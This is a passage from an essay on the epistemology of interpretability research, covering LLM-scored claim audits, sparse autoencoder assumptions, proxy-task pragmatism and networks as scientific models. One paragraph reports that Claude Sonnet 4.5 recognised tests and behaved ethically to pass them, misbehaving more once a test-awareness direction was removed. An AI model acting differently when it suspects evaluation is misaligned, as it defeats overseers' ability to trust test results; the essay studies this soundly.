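The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims. People wrote the definitions of the rungs and reviewed the reasoning behind the worked examples that guided the scoring. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of 1, and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of 2. So 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so brevity doesn't explain it. Papers that searched for circuits averaged 64%, and applied papers averaged 35%.

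Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, which was below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven gave the same wording score to 34.4% of the claims. The share of claims judged to have a gap ranged from 34.4% (DeepSeek V3) to 65.6% (Mistral Large). Claude Opus 4.5, working from a fixed prompt without the tools and human oversight of the first round, found gaps in only 41.9%.

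The figure of about half is therefore uncertain, and it also depends on how readers understand a few common words. The scoring guide put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By that standard, a probe would be enough to justify the word, and the example's gap of 2 would disappear. In 12 of the 99 claims with a gap, the whole gap came from conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and ignoring those lowers the rate to 47.0%.

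Joshi and colleagues stress that a gap in wording doesn't make a finding unreliable, and one of the papers with such gaps reported results that several groups had replicated. The audit does show that a reader often can't tell from a verb what the researchers did. Under their checklist, authors state the quantity they measured, the explanations they haven't ruled out, and the models and texts to which the result applies. Stating these would help more than agreeing on a meaning for "encodes".

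### The ontology that a tool brings

Careful wording can't correct for a tool that can't find certain categories. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder in each type of sparse autoencoder can mark out only regions of certain shapes. If the activations for some property don't fill a region of the right shape, no entry in the autoencoder's dictionary can be active for that property alone.

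Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the activations are (1, 0) for a review full of praise, (0, 1) for a harsh one and (0.5, 0.5) for a lukewarm one. In the simplest type of autoencoder, which uses the function that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU), an entry is active when

w · h + b > 0

The lukewarm review lies halfway between the other two, so its value of w · h + b is the average of theirs. If that average is above zero, at least one of their values is too, so no entry can be active for lukewarm reviews alone. The autoencoder can still reconstruct them by combining half of a "praise" entry with half of a "harsh" entry.

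A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 can use only one dictionary entry per review. Suppose it has three entries, which point towards the three kinds of review. For the lukewarm review, the inner products are 0.5 with "praise", 0.5 with "harsh" and 0.71 with "lukewarm", so the autoencoder selects the third entry. For the review full of praise, they are 1, 0 and 0.71, so it selects the first. This dictionary has a separate category for lukewarm reviews, while the other treats them as a mixture, even though both describe the same activations of the same network.

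Hindupur and colleagues summarise the assumptions of three popular types:

| Type | What it assumes about properties | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A flat boundary separates each property from the rest | Properties that need a curved boundary |
| JumpReLU | The same | The same |
| TopK | Properties differ in direction, and all need the same number of dimensions | Properties that need more or fewer dimensions than the others |

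TopK has the second problem because it uses the same number of entries for every input. Representing whether a statement is true may take only one dimension, while representing the days of the week takes two because they form a loop. A value of k that suits one will be wrong for the other. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more entries for some inputs than for others.

In experiments on artificial data and on activations from real models, Hindupur and colleagues found that autoencoders missed properties that didn't fit the autoencoders' assumptions. They designed another autoencoder, SpaDE, that allows for curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and it found properties the others had missed. But SpaDE must have limits too, and researchers can choose the right tool only if they already know something about how the network arranges its properties, which is part of what they want to find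 out.

Using several tools with different assumptions can help. If a ReLU autoencoder and a TopK autoencoder both find a category, it is less likely to be an artifact of either tool. Agreement between ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders would be less informative, because both assume flat boundaries.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

Some researchers prefer not to settle what a model really represents. At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead judge its work by "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and are chosen so that success on them is evidence of progress toward the team's real goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only if those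 fail.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's usual tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction for awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found a serious fault in the tests without having a complete account of the model.

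The team's other example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or for what purpose. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false.

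One reader objected that important science often comes from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team doesn't reject curiosity-driven work, but wants researchers to limit their time on it and check the results on a proxy task.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task may not carry over to new conditions. Edits to a model's factual knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering and probes can fail on unfamiliar text. Several explanations of the model's internal workings may predict the same success on the proxy task but different results elsewhere. Without evidence that rules some of them out, nobody knows when the method will fail.

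Both sides cite the disappointing autoencoder probes. The pragmatists conclude that a practical test can expose a weakness that doesn't appear in reconstruction scores, while Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training data didn't determine which features would generalise. Both conclusions can be true, and together they suggest that a proxy task should include conditions unlike those in which researchers developed the method. Including them makes the pragmatic test stronger, but no set of tests can cover every condition a model will encounter.

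The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows that practical work can depend on a claim about representation. To conclude that the model would misbehave about 8% of the time if it didn't suspect a test, we have to assume that subtracting the direction removed that suspicion and changed nothing else that affected the result. If the direction also represented some of the model's caution, part of the 8% would be an effect of the edit. The more limited conclusion, that the original 0% could not be trusted, requires much weaker assumptions.

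The pragmatists seem right that researchers needn't identify every feature before doing something useful. Joshi and colleagues partly agree, because they think different tasks require different amounts of detail. A classifier can still sort reviews into positive and negative if an inventory replaces "opinion" and "topic" with two reversible weighted sums of them, because it can undo the mixing. Steering may require only the right subspace, but editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual feature. How much a researcher has to show therefore depends on how the result will be used, including how different the new conditions will be.

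### Networks as idealised models

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes model-directed interpretation, which concerns how a network reaches its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which concerns the phenomenon it was trained on. People easily slip from a model-directed claim, such as "The network relies on uneven pigment to detect melanoma", to a world-directed one, such as "Uneven pigment is a sign of melanoma".

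The most optimistic account of how to get from facts about a network to claims about the world compares networks with toy models. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even a weak preference produces a segregated board. No real city resembles the board, where moving costs nothing and no institution discriminates. But Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), argues that such a model can represent cities if we have a rule for translating facts about it into claims about them. For example, the rule might translate the fact that segregation is inevitable on the board into the claim that real cities are susceptible to it.

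Sullivan applies this to a network that detects melanoma from photographs. The network receives each photograph, resized to 299 by 299 pixels, as a grid of numbers that looks nothing like a mole. The lack of resemblance doesn't matter if we can translate the numbers back, just as we can learn what someone looks like from a colour-inverted portrait. If an interpretability method shows that certain differences in pigment led to a classification, we can infer that such differences may indicate melanoma.

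Sullivan holds that most networks have high "link uncertainty", meaning that little outside evidence connects what a network does with how the world works. Until someone supplies that evidence, the network provides only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how things could be. This is still useful because it gives scientists a hypothesis to test.

Duede also compares networks with highly idealised models, but is more doubtful about their hidden layers. A network's inputs and outputs stand for things that people measured, so the network as a whole represents something, but it doesn't follow that the parts in between do. Duede's example is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. Its builders saw that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and that later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that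 the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that this conclusion assumes that the layers build complex concepts out of simpler ones, which the builders needed to show.

That criticism is fair for conclusions based on looking at activations, but it now seems too strong as a general claim, because experiments like those on Othello-GPT give reasons to think that particular features represent particular things. Those experiments are model-directed, however. They show that the network uses something like a board, and we know how Othello boards work only because we know the rules.

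### Can the architecture supply the warrant?

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that comparing networks with toy models overlooks how scientists use toy models. Schelling's readers know that a piece stands for a household and a square for a home, and they reason about the city by reasoning about the pieces. People who use a network usually just read off its prediction and draw a conclusion from it, without connecting the parts of the network to parts of the world. Kieval thinks probes and edits don't supply this connection, because they explain the network and not the thing it models.

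A philosopher could answer that using one thing to draw conclusions about another always counts as representation. Kieval thinks this makes the idea almost trivial, but is reluctant to deny that such successful tools represent anything. To resolve this, Kieval proposes looking at the architecture. The design of the protein network AlphaFold 2, for example, requires its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, then the first and third can be at most 9 units apart.

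Knowledge about the subject has therefore shaped what the network can learn. According to Kieval, this gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the network's features track real structure, even if nobody can interpret them. A general-purpose design applied without such knowledge gives scientists less reason to believe this.

The proposal explains why a design that suits its subject deserves more trust, but it doesn't support most world-directed claims. The triangle inequality holds for any objects in space, so it rules out impossible shapes but does little to show which possible shape is right. A built-in theory can also be wrong, as it might be for the LSTM whose encodings let influence run only down a company's hierarchy. And the warrant applies to the network as a whole, so it doesn't establish what any one feature stands for.

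### Inference from the whole model

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, avoid the problem by not interpreting the model's parts. In a simple regression, each number has a meaning. When they predicted students' maths grades from their Portuguese grades, both on a scale from 0 to 20, the slope was 0.77, so an extra point in Portuguese went with about three quarters of a point more in maths. A neural network that used all the recorded information about the students predicted better, but none of its weights has a meaning like the slope's. The network's average squared error on new students was 8.9, compared with 16.0 for that regression and 12.4 for a regression with all the same inputs.

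Their method has four steps:

1. State the question as a quantity. Here it is the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that a perfect network would determine this quantity. A network trained to minimise squared error would ideally output the average maths grade of students with a given set of characteristics. Averaging its outputs over all students with the same Portuguese grade then gives the answer.
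3. Do the same calculation with the real network and real data.
4. Estimate the error, for instance by retraining the network on resampled data and checking how much the answer changes.

For example, suppose that among students with 12 in Portuguese, the network predicts a maths grade of 13 for half and 9 for the other half, depending on their other characteristics. The estimate for a Portuguese grade of 12 is the average, 11. In the real data, the estimates were reliable for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, but very uncertain outside that range because few students had such grades.

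This method gives the clearest justification for drawing conclusions about the world from a network, because researchers using it state what the network estimates and how wrong the estimate may be. But the conclusions are limited to association. They don't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths, which Freiesleben and colleagues point out would require further causal assumptions. The method also can't find new categories, because it works only with variables that somebody had already decided to record, such as Portuguese grades, absences and study time.

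### Testing what a feature suggests

A learned feature might suggest a category that nobody had recorded, but only as a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues point out that a network may predict its data through a different process from the one that produced them. They recommend turning the finding into a precise prediction and testing it with new data, measurements or experiments, if possible without using the network.

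Researchers can look inside a scientific model for hypotheses about its subject, as Simon and Zou did in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on a protein language model, which learns from chains of amino acids instead of words. One feature was active on a short pattern called the Nudix box, which occurs in a family of enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, the database they used to interpret the features. This suggested that Swiss-Prot was missing the label, and a separate database, InterPro, did list the pattern for that protein.

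InterPro's entry didn't rely on the autoencoder, so the check supports a claim about the protein as well as one about the network. But biologists had already named the Nudix box, so the feature extended a known category to one more case. The check also compared two databases and involved no experiment on the protein. To support a new category, researchers would need a feature that matched no known pattern, a prediction about what the proteins that activate it have in common, and a laboratory test of that prediction on proteins absent from the model's training data.
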